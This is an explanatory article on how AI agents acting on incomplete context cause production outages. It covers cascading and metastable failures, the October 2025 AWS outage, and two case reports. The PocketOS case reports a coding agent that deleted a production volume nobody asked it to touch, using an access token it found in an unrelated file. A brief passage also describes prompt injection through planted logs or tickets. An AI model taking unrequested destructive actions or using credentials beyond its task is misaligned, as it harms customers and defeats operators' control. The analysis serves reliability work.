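# AI Agents Acting on Incomplete Context in Production Infrastructure: How They Cause Outages and Why Blame Is Hard to Assign

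## AI agents in production systems and the context they lack

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read from and change other computer systems. Companies now let agents work in production, meaning the live systems that users depend on, where the agents restart services, reroute traffic, edit configuration and delete resources. An agent can take a step that is valid, permitted and sensible given the information it has, and still cause an outage because it lacks the fact that made the step dangerous. It is hard to prevent these outages or to decide who is responsible for them.

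### A small service

A hypothetical online shop that sells concert tickets runs its ordering service as three identical copies, called instances, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. Every order has to reach the same database. Opening a database connection is slow, so the ordering, payment and search services share a pool of 100 open connections. When all 100 are in use, the next request waits. The clients, which are the shop's apps and web pages, resend any request that isn't answered within a few seconds.

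This works well on an ordinary day. If someone restarts one instance, though, the other two take over its share of the requests, the restarted one has to borrow connections again, and clients whose orders failed in the meantime retry. A restart that nobody notices when 40 connections are in use could start an outage when 87 are.

The shop's engineers keep its configuration as code. They describe the infrastructure they want in files, including the number and type of machines, the network and the firewall. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with what exists and sends the cloud provider the commands needed to make the infrastructure match. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two small edits with very different effects. To change a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from "standard" to "spot", a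 different purchasing option for the same machine, an engineer edits a single attribute, and Terraform destroys the machine and builds a new one. Turning on boot diagnostics for that machine is also a small edit, but Terraform can apply it without destroying the machine.

### How an agent works, and which agents matter here

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent connects a user, a model and a set of tools, and Anthropic documents the same loop for its own agent. The loop starts when an engineer types a request or an alert comes in. The harness, a program around the model, sends it that text with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a command that lists the running instances. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model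 returns a final answer.

That growing text is the agent's context. The model has general knowledge from its training, so it can explain what a connection pool is, but everything it knows about this shop on this afternoon comes from the context. Space in the context is limited, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) lists strategies for managing it among the harness's jobs. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026) describes work in Google's site reliability engineering (SRE), its discipline for keeping large services running. Google's engineers keep the text at each step as short as they can, because over a long incident the model may otherwise lose track of what is happening or invent things.

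Two kinds of agent can gain access to production, in different ways. A coding agent works for a developer who wants a bug fixed or a configuration file tidied. It often runs on the developer's own machine, with whatever credentials are stored there. If those credentials give access to production, the agent can change it, even though nobody decided that it should. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say an agent must not run on its developer's standing credentials, because one errant prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide.

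A remediation agent, by contrast, is built to detect faults in a running system and repair them. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent gives an example. At 3:47 in the morning, an alert reports high memory use on a production application. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over about two hours, finds no recent deployment, and retrieves a record that a restart fixed a similar fault on January 15, 2026. It proposes a restart, which a person must approve in Review mode but which the agent carries out without approval in Autonomous mode. Memory use falls to 42% and the incident closes. The agent can run any Azure command that its assigned role allows, except deletions and anything that touches the store of secrets.

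Other providers require human approval at different points. The agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, starts investigating when an alert or ticket arrives and proposes an exact operation with the steps to undo it, but runs nothing until someone approves. Google's AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents and asks first on critical ones. Microsoft reported figures in 2026 that are well beyond a pilot, with more than 1,300 agents on its own services and over 35,000 incidents mitigated. The figures come from a product launch announcement, which doesn't include the number of repairs that failed or made things worse.

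### The operators' vocabulary

Operators can set a limit on failure with a service level objective, which is a target for some measured property of a service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* expresses the target as an upper bound on the measurement or a range it must stay within. The shop might want 99.99% of requests to succeed. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. If the target success rate is *S* and *N* requests arrive in the period, the service may fail (1 − *S*) × *N* of them. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and can fail 250 of them under a 99.99% target. Applied to time, the same target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year.

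With a quarterly target of 99.999%, a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses a fifth of the error budget. Google's teams may release new versions while some budget remains, and they pause releases if violations exhaust it. A rule like this covers releases but not restarts, so it doesn't restrict a remediation agent unless someone extends it.

Blast radius is the set of systems and users that an action can affect if it goes wrong. The term is common in chaos engineering, where engineers break parts of a live system on purpose to find out how the rest copes. According to O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a well-designed set-up causes minor problems for a few customers and so prevents a big outage. A talk at a USENIX reliability conference defined each service's blast radius by the tenants and resources affected, and worked out the worst-case impact of each type of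 failure. Designers can shrink the blast radius with partitions, which AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares to the bulkheads that confine a leak to one section of a ship. The ticket shop has no such partitions, because ordering, payment and search all share one pool.

Blast radius also changes from hour to hour. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means removing a group of servers from the load balancer so that their traffic goes elsewhere. The risk is normally low but may be high during a regional traffic peak. The command is the same in both cases, so an agent that judges only the command cannot tell them apart.

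After an outage, the people involved write an incident review, or postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions taken, the root causes and the follow-up work. Google usually requires one after visible downtime, any loss of data, a monitoring failure, or an intervention by an on-call engineer, such as rerouting traffic. If an agent reroutes the traffic instead and users notice nothing, the near miss may not be reviewed, because no engineer intervened.

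### Patil's statement of the problem

In a guest article for VentureBeat in May 2026, Sayali Patil, an engineer who spent more than six years on infrastructure automation at Cisco and Splunk, described an incident in which an agent acted on incomplete context. "The action was technically correct given the agent's context," Patil wrote, but it set off a cascade in which trouble in one part of the infrastructure added load or errors to others, which then failed too. By the time of the incident review, three teams were arguing over whether the agent or the infrastructure had failed.

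Patil illustrates this with a remediation agent that finds a service responding slowly and restarts its cluster. At that moment, three other services are handling peak traffic, the connection pool they share is 87% full, and a database they depend on is rebuilding an index in the background. The restart causes a thundering herd, in which many clients return at once, and the slow service turns into a wider outage. Patil says a human about to run a chaos experiment would normally check the dashboards and the error budget first, whereas the agent acts on the anomaly without doing so.

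This is a practitioner's argument. Patil reports having seen the failure happen but names no company, date or incident, and the article recommends a remedy of Patil's own, a "resilience budget". Patil says records are scarce because teams log such an event as a restart or a saturated pool and leave out the agent. That is plausible, but records would also be scarce if these outages were rare.

Not every agent acts on such limited context. At Google, a risk check runs before each action an agent proposes and considers the error budget, ongoing deployments, active incidents and the time of day.

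A monitor must have produced the 87% figure in the example. If the agent could have queried that monitor but didn't, one reviewer will blame incomplete context and another a careless investigation, and both will have a point. The dispute among Patil's three teams could begin with this question.

### Four kinds of missing context

Some facts are missing because no monitor reports them. Google's chapter on objectives describes a search service whose servers respond quickly while users wait on JavaScript in the web page, a delay the team misses because it measures only the server. Averages can also hide peaks. A system that receives 200 requests a second in every even-numbered second and none in the odd ones has the same average load as one that receives a steady 100 a second, but its peak is twice as high. An agent that reads only the average will miss this difference. Papapanagiotou and colleagues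 attribute part of the problem to engineers' tendency to add alerts after something has broken, which means the alerts cover failures that have already happened.

The interface an agent uses to reach a system can also leave gaps in its context. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that infrastructure code lists what exists but cannot easily supply live measurements, and that Azure offered its real-time service health checks only through the web portal. An agent working through infrastructure code or the command line would have missed those checks, however capable its model.

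Other facts reach the agent but are outdated. Patil's example is a dependency graph (a map of which service relies on which) drawn before engineers split a service in two the previous month. The agent plans as if the service were still whole, and nothing in its context shows that the graph is outdated. Records of past repairs can also become misleading. The January record in Microsoft's example would still be accurate in June, but if the payment service had moved onto the same pool in March, a restart would now affect that service too.

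*Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (Vaidhyanathan, Villegas et al., 2026) argues that stale memory matters more than a small context window for agents in cloud operations, because a larger window does not help when its contents are unreliable. The reasoning seems right, but this is a position paper and does not measure the effect. Vendors are working on the problem. AWS says its agent keeps a continuously updated map of resources and their relationships, and *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser), the blog post that accompanies Google's paper, treats continuous access to production data as a condition for correct decisions.

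Agents also lack knowledge that only people hold. Patil mentions a pending deployment that changes what depends on what, thin on-call staffing over a holiday weekend, and a promise to a customer that rules out any extra risk until Monday. Patil considers this a structural limit on what machines can observe, one that a better model will not remove. That seems too strong for part of the list. Deployments leave entries in change logs, which Google's agents already read, and many companies keep the on-call rota in software that an agent could query. But the rota will not show that the only engineer who understands the database is on a plane, and the promise to the customer may exist only in a salesperson's memory. Organisations can make more of this knowledge available to agents by writing it down, but some of it will always go unrecorded.

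Human approval helps with this kind of gap only if the approver knows something the agent doesn't. In Microsoft's example, the person who wakes at 3:47 sees a summary of the agent's own context: the memory trend, the lack of recent deployments and the January precedent. An approver who happens to know about tomorrow's ticket sale may refuse, but one who doesn't will probably approve, and the decision will then have human approval even though it was made from the same incomplete facts.

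Finally, the instruction may not specify the target or the scope. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, notes that operational tasks often arrive with details missing and that imprecise objectives can lead to changes that affect availability. Suppose a developer at the ticket shop tells a coding agent to "delete the old test instances". "Old" could mean unused for a week or for a year. Two of the machines with "test" in their names began as tests but now serve customers. The developer knows this but did not think to mention it. Unlike in the other cases, the agent can often get the missing fact by asking one question. Microsoft advises customers to supply scope boundaries, known workloads and common failure patterns in advance.

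These kinds of missing context overlap. A deployment that only its author knows about on Monday can leave the dependency graph out of date by Wednesday. The distinction is still useful because each kind needs a different remedy. For example, adding a monitor doesn't clarify a vague instruction.

### Two neighbouring failures

Attackers can plant false instructions or false evidence where an agent will read them, such as in a log line or a support ticket. Security researchers call planting instructions prompt injection. The agent may then do something that looks reasonable given its context, as in Patil's example, but here an attacker has manipulated that context, so preventing the failure is a security problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list prompt injection as a separate risk from automation that accidentally amplifies an outage, and Bilal and colleagues give it its own threat model.

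An agent may also break a rule that is in its context. If its instructions forbid changes to production and it makes one anyway, more context would not have helped. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from missing context. When a session grows long, a harness may summarise the earlier part to save space, and Vaidhyanathan and colleagues list lost information among the drawbacks. If the summary dropped the prohibition, the agent acted on incomplete context. To find out, a reviewer needs the text the model received at that step, not just the engineer's original instructions.

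## Models of how a sound local action becomes an outage

An agent that cannot read the load on a service still has to decide whether to restart it. Decision theorists call this choice under partial observation, because the result depends on facts the agent only partly knows. The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible result's harm multiplied by its probability.

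### Restarting without knowing the load

Suppose the ticket shop's ordering service has become slow. Restarting it does no harm at low load but causes 300 minutes of outage at high load, which has a probability of 0.05. Leaving it alone does as much harm as 10 minutes of outage, whatever the load. The agent can also check the load first, which does as much harm as 1 minute of outage, and restart only if the load is low.

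| Action | Cost at low load (probability 0.95) | Cost at high load (probability 0.05) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without checking | 0 | 300 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Check, then restart only if load is low | 1 | 11 | 1.5 |

Restarting without checking works in 19 cases out of 20, but it has the highest expected loss. An agent that acts as if the most likely state were certain will choose it every time. It is better than doing nothing only if the probability of high load is below 1 in 30. Checking first is the best option when that probability is between about 0.35% and 90%, so the agent needs only a rough estimate to choose correctly.

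A team may take a long time to notice the mistake, because ten blind restarts in a row will all go well about 60% of the time. By then, the team may have decided to give the agent more freedom.

The 5% could also be too low. If it is the share of a typical week when load is high, it understates the probability of high load when an alert arrives, because services slow down more often under high load. If the alert is four times as likely at high load as at low load, that probability is about 17% by Bayes' rule. The expected loss from restarting without checking the load then rises from 15 minutes to 52.

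The benefit of checking depends on how accurate the reading is. Suppose the check wrongly reports low load in a fraction *m* of the high-load cases. The expected loss from checking first is then 1.5 + 14.5*m* minutes, so at *m* = 0.59 checking is no better than leaving the service alone. An hourly average or a cached reading could plausibly miss that many short peaks.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, point out that access controls establish whether an agent may change a resource, but not whether the change is safe in the circumstances. Their list of agent failures includes "stale evidence bias", in which an agent acts on outdated metrics. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent has to keep a database's disks below 80% full. Assuming that a directory called "active" holds backups in progress, it deletes the contents, which are the production database's only restore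 points. The agent has permission to do this, and the service would keep running normally until a disk failed, so the loss could go unnoticed for months.

### From lost capacity to a wider outage

The 300 minutes in the table is an assumption. In practice, the harm from a restart depends on how far the failures spread. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* attributes the growth of a cascade to positive feedback, in which each failure makes further failures more likely.

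It often starts with lost capacity, as when someone restarts one of the ticket shop's three instances. In Google's example, a cluster that handles 1,000 requests a second suddenly receives 1,200 because another cluster has failed. The number it answers successfully then drops well below 1,000 a second, because an overloaded server holds more unfinished requests in memory, takes longer over each one and may crash.

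The load balancer can then make things worse even when it works as designed. It regularly tests each server and stops sending requests to any that don't respond. A server that is too busy to answer the test looks the same as a broken one, so the load balancer removes it, and the remaining servers get its share of the requests. Servers that crash and restart meet the full load at once and crash again. In Google's example, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 almost certainly won't stop the crashes, because by then few servers are healthy. If only one in ten is, the load has to fall to about 1,000 before the others can recover.

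Retries add further load. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100 new ones each second. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 in the next second, and so on. Retries at several layers multiply. If the ticket shop's app makes up to four attempts to place an order, and the ordering service makes up to four attempts to reach the database each time, a single order can produce 16 database queries.

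To prevent a thundering herd, in which many clients reconnect at once, Google tells engineers to make clients wait longer after each failure and to add a random amount to the wait. Without the randomness, a brief network fault can synchronise the clients, so their retries arrive in waves.

Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, can be used to calculate when a shared connection pool will run out. It states that the average number of connections in use equals the number of queries per second times the number of seconds each query holds a connection. If the ticket shop's services send 870 queries a second and each takes a tenth of a second, they occupy 87 of the 100 connections. The pool then runs out if queries take just 15% longer. With 40 connections in use, they would have to take two and a half times as long. A restarted instance that is reloading its data could well slow queries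 by 15%. Payment and search requests would then have to wait as well, although nobody touched those services.

*Agentic AI Has an Observability Blind Spot Nobody Is Talking About* (Patil, 2026) gives a variant of the VentureBeat example in which the platform reports a successful restart after three seconds, and then four dependent services fail. Patil adds that a restarted service needs spare disk capacity for 60 to 90 seconds while it rebuilds its data in memory, and a background index rebuild can use 30% of that capacity without triggering an alert.

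Patil again names no company or date, but reports that chaos experiments on Cisco networks found the same conditions, including a connection pool that was 89% full because of an unrelated batch job. The monitoring systems had recorded all of these conditions, so checking them would have been easy, but nobody looked at them together before deciding how much stress to put on the system.

### Controllers in conflict

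Automatic controllers make many of the changes in a large system. One adds machines when load rises, another moves traffic away from slow servers, and a third removes machines that sit idle. Each measures something and corrects it. They conflict when one controller's correction disturbs what another measures.

Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, describes a hypothetical outage caused by AI agents in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). A database is slow, so a performance agent doubles its capacity. A cost agent finds what looks like unused capacity and starts merging database instances, while a routing agent sends more traffic through the database. Two minutes later the database is down, and it takes three days to reconstruct why. Vaccaro writes that an agent often can't tell whether another agent's change was a mistake it should reverse or a deliberate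 decision it should leave in place. Cisco sells the kind of monitoring that the article recommends.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real case involving conventional software at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, based on the platform's internal incident review. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Servers sent it regular signals, called heartbeats. When a server's heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it.

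Then several servers crashed. The others took on their load and became too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager treated them as crashed too. It could put a server to sleep almost immediately, but waking one took longer because it involved setting up virtual machines. Meanwhile, even fewer servers carried the load, and they also began to miss heartbeats. By the time the replacements woke up, the manager had put the old servers to sleep, and the replacements were overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

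Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start. They proved that it restores the minimum number of servers if the delay is longer than the time to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. The proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, but it doesn't require the manager to have information about why heartbeats are missing. This seems to me the most useful part for agents, which will often lack that information. Adding new capacity before removing the old is safer whether the cause is a crash or an overload.

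One incident they cite from earlier work began when an air conditioner failed. A processor overheated, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The load balancer had no temperature data, and designers rarely include temperature in their models of load.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe these cases with a general model. They assign each component a number that measures how far it is from its goal, such as the number of servers still missing. They prove that a lasting failure of this kind requires a loop of components in which each one can take an action that raises the next one's number or keeps it from falling. The loop alone doesn't guarantee a failure, which also depends on the order of the actions. A component's own actions never raise its own number, so a reviewer who inspects the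 components one at a time will find each of them working towards its goal.

### Metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for failures that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. In this framework, a stable system recovers from temporary overloads without help. A vulnerable system handles its normal load well, but a trigger can push it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded and completes very little useful work.

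Companies choose to run vulnerable systems because those systems cost less. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can answer.

In a blog post, Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their work, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such failures well. That criticism seems fair, though a shared name makes it easier to compare incidents.

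#### A worked example

A larger version of the ticket shop's ordering service might have ten instances that can each serve 100 requests a second. Customers send 800 requests a second, and the client retries each failed request up to three times. An agent restarts three slow instances at once. The other seven can serve only 700 requests a second, so some requests fail, and the retries push the number of attempts above 800 a second.

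Overloaded servers can also waste work by finishing a request after the client has stopped waiting, or by answering a retry of a request they have already answered. If this takes up 30% of their work, then when the three instances return, all ten together produce only 1,000 × 0.7 = 700 useful responses a second.

Let *f* be the probability that an attempt fails. The service loses a request only if all four attempts fail, which has probability *f*⁴. The number of requests that succeed must match the useful capacity:

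800(1 − *f*⁴) = 700

This gives *f*⁴ = 0.125, so *f* is about 0.59. The offered load, meaning the total number of attempts a second, is

800(1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³) ≈ 1,730

The servers can handle 1,000 attempts a second and receive 1,730, so they stay overloaded and keep wasting 30% of their work. One request in eight fails permanently, even though the restart is over and customers are sending no more requests than before.

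Turning retries off ends the failure. The offered load drops to 800 requests a second, so the servers are no longer overloaded, stop wasting work, and can answer every request. Allowing one retry instead of three would not be enough, because the load would still be about 1,080. The failure depends on the wasted work as well as the retries. If overloaded servers wasted nothing, the ten instances could serve 1,000 requests a second and would soon catch up.

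At a demand of 600, the same restart is harmless because the seven remaining instances can serve 700. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a trigger cannot cause a metastable failure if it removes less capacity than the system has to spare. The restart removes 300, which is less than the 400 the service has to spare at a demand of 600, but more than the 200 it has to spare at 800. In this model, a restart at a demand of 690 causes no overload, but one at 710 starts an overload that lasts until someone intervenes.

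The example rests on several assumptions:

- Demand stays constant, and the load balancer spreads attempts evenly.
- Every attempt has the same chance of failing, independently of earlier attempts.
- Servers waste exactly 30% of their work when they receive more attempts than they can handle, and nothing otherwise.
- The restart lasts long enough for retries to build up.
- No server crashes, and nobody adds capacity.

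Real overloads are less regular than this. For instance, waste usually grows as queues lengthen, and a request that has just failed is more likely than average to fail again. The exact figures therefore matter less than the mechanism, which also appears in more detailed models and in a real database.

#### Simulations and an experiment

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. A burst of 20 requests a second, lasting 200 seconds, filled the queue, which still hadn't emptied 600 seconds after the burst ended. Once about 90 requests are waiting, a new one waits longer than nine seconds, so its client times out and sends another. When the simulation cut arrivals to 8 a second after the burst, the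 server recovered quickly. In the version without retries, metastability cannot occur, because the queue drains whenever requests arrive more slowly than the server answers them.

Huang and colleagues produced the same effect in a three-server MongoDB database handling about 6,200 successful requests a second. They briefly cut the processor capacity of the main server and let clients retry up to four times.

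| Cut in processor capacity | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the run that didn't recover, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell by about 90%, compared with one in eight in the example above. The difference between a brief dip and a lasting failure was one extra second, or two percentage points of processor capacity. An agent is unlikely to predict the outcome that precisely, even with good monitoring. It could more realistically learn that the system is close to its limit and leave it alone.

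Farahbakhsh and colleagues think earlier work focuses too much on overload, which they regard as a symptom. They also classify persistent oscillation, as in the gaming incident, as metastable. In their model of a retry storm, the server answers requests in order of arrival and spends more and more of its time on retries of requests it has already answered. If it answered first attempts before retries, the failure would not occur even if clients kept retrying. In the worked example, this would amount to removing the 30% waste.

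#### Metastable failures in public incident reports

Huang and colleagues looked through published incident reports to find out whether metastable failures happen outside models. They searched more than 600, according to the conference slides by Huang (2022), and found 21 cases. One more case, from inside Twitter, brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade to metastable failures.

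Undetected bugs and engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration, triggered about 45% of the failures, and load spikes were involved in about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers cut load directly, such as by throttling or dropping requests, in more than 55% of cases. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days.

These percentages describe a small set of outages, most of them serious enough for a company to publish a report. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers relied on their own judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. The survey shows that metastable failures occur at many organisations, but not how likely a particular restart is to cause one. It also predates the use of AI agents in operations, so researchers have to measure agents' effects on live systems separately.

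One of the cases began in 2017, when engineers restarted the servers of an Apache Cassandra database one after another for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on the data it had missed while also handling new requests, and the overload sustained itself until they turned off a feature. In other cases, restarting servers was part of the fix because it emptied their queues. This is another reason for an agent not to rely on a record showing only that a restart once worked.

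Some outages start long after the action that led to them. In July 2021, Microsoft Azure engineers released faulty code on the Friday before a holiday weekend. The code used extra processor time, which did no visible harm while traffic was low. When normal traffic returned after the weekend, the system became overloaded. A check right after the release would probably have found nothing wrong.

The fix for one outage can also contribute to the next. During an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB in 2014, storage servers stopped trying to reach an overloaded locking service after several attempts and took themselves out of service. Engineers concluded that servers should keep retrying. About a year later, in a similar incident at DynamoDB, another Amazon database, storage servers kept retrying and greatly increased the overload. People made these decisions with time to think and an incident review to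 work from, so humans as well as agents can act on an incomplete understanding of a system.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, conventional automation at AWS applied an outdated plan, and the resulting failures disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB and find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes new plans listing which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

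One Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them and started a clean-up to delete much older plans. At that moment the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when made but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was in use again, and this removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

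This happened at 11:48 PM Pacific time. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS problem at 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM.

Vaccaro describes this as two systems that each worked correctly and failed only because of their timing. AWS calls it a latent defect, specifically a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Both descriptions can be true, because the delayed Enactor's action was sound for the state it had recorded, but its designers could still have made it check again before each change.

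EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, remained impaired after DynamoDB was restored. Machines already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones. An EC2 management program has to hold a lease on each physical server and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, many leases expired. At 2:25 the program began to re-establish leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. The program then queued more attempts, which added to the work.

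AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after the DNS fault that triggered it had gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14, after trying several other steps, they limited incoming work and restarted selected management hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the program had re-established all the leases.

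The recovery then caused trouble elsewhere. Because network updates were backlogged, new machines started before they received their network configuration. Some of these machines failed the automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers and later passed them, so the load balancers repeatedly removed healthy capacity and put it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, which led another automatic mechanism to take whole zones out of service for some load balancers. At 9:36 engineers switched that mechanism off, and the connection errors stopped.

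Conventional programs, with no language model involved, acted on outdated information, kept an overload going after its trigger was gone, and removed healthy servers because of misleading health checks. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Engineers could trace the fault to a fixed rule that required only one check, at the start, and change that rule. An agent chooses its own sequence of checks and commands, and the sequence may differ between runs, so a similar delay between a check and a command can occur at points no designer has examined. Human approval can lengthen that delay. If an agent reads the load at 3:47 and an engineer approves the restart at 4:05, the reading is 18 minutes old when the command runs, unless the agent checks again.

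## Case reports of agents that damaged production systems

The programs behind the AWS outage of October 2025 followed fixed rules. In four cases that became public between July 2025 and April 2026, however, a language-model agent itself chose the command that deleted a live system or its data. The people involved mostly agree on what the agent did but often disagree about who was at fault.

### DataTalks.Club

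Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. He used Terraform to manage the AWS infrastructure for its course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed all of that infrastructure on the night of February 26.

Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it has created. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything in the current state file, so a command meant to remove a few test machines will delete production if the file lists production resources.

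Grigorev had asked the agent to add a second website to the existing setup. The agent advised creating a separate setup, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-management software company Rootly, he recalls expecting five or six new resources and seeing about a hundred. He had turned off the agent's requests for permission, so it was already creating them when he stopped it.

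At this point production was intact, with some duplicate resources alongside it. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the real state file from the old laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one that listed production. It then proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to remove resources that Terraform had created. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and the proposal seemed logical to him, so he let the agent run the command. It deleted the database, the servers, the network and the load balancers.

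The platform lost two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. AWS had also deleted the nightly backups along with the database, which Grigorev hadn't expected. To get a quick response, he had to buy a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

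The missing state file only produced duplicates. Production came under threat when the correct file was restored, because deleting everything listed in the state file was safe only while it listed nothing but duplicates. Fortune (2026) leaves out this step, which mattered most, and attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete.

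Grigorev approved the command without knowing the crucial fact. The agent had unpacked the archive, so it either had that fact in its context or could have found it by listing the file's contents.

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He blames himself for letting an agent run Terraform, for never fully testing a restore and for making the database too easy to delete. In the interview he says he doesn't blame Claude, but he also says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand. If so, the agent affected the outcome, even though he accepts responsibility.

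### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. PocketOS's developers were using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the company kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026).

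The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to. It needed an access token to send the request to Railway and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The single request took nine seconds and deleted the production database along with the backups in the same volume.

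When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026), advised readers to treat the details with skepticism because some came from the chatbot.

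If the agent really was guessing, it acted on incomplete context, though it could have looked up the volume or asked Crane. It may also have broken an instruction, quoted in its reply, not to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to code, so deleting a volume went against the instruction's purpose but not its wording. Crane considers the deletion a violation.

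The next morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, although the payment system was still billing them.

Crane blames both vendors. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions did not stop this one. Railway let a single request delete a production volume without confirmation, stored the volume's backups inside the volume itself, and issued tokens with far too many permissions. It was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents to the same system. Crane left the model's own responsibility for a later post.

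Railway replied within days. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026) confirms the request and an important design flaw. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface (API) took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions. Abdelwahab also faults the agent, which nobody had told to delete a database, and argues that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production.

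Crane was wrong about the backups, understandably, because the deletion had made them look unavailable. Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disaster recovery, and it recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides had confirmed this by April 30. Crane's post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, still describes three months of bookings as lost.

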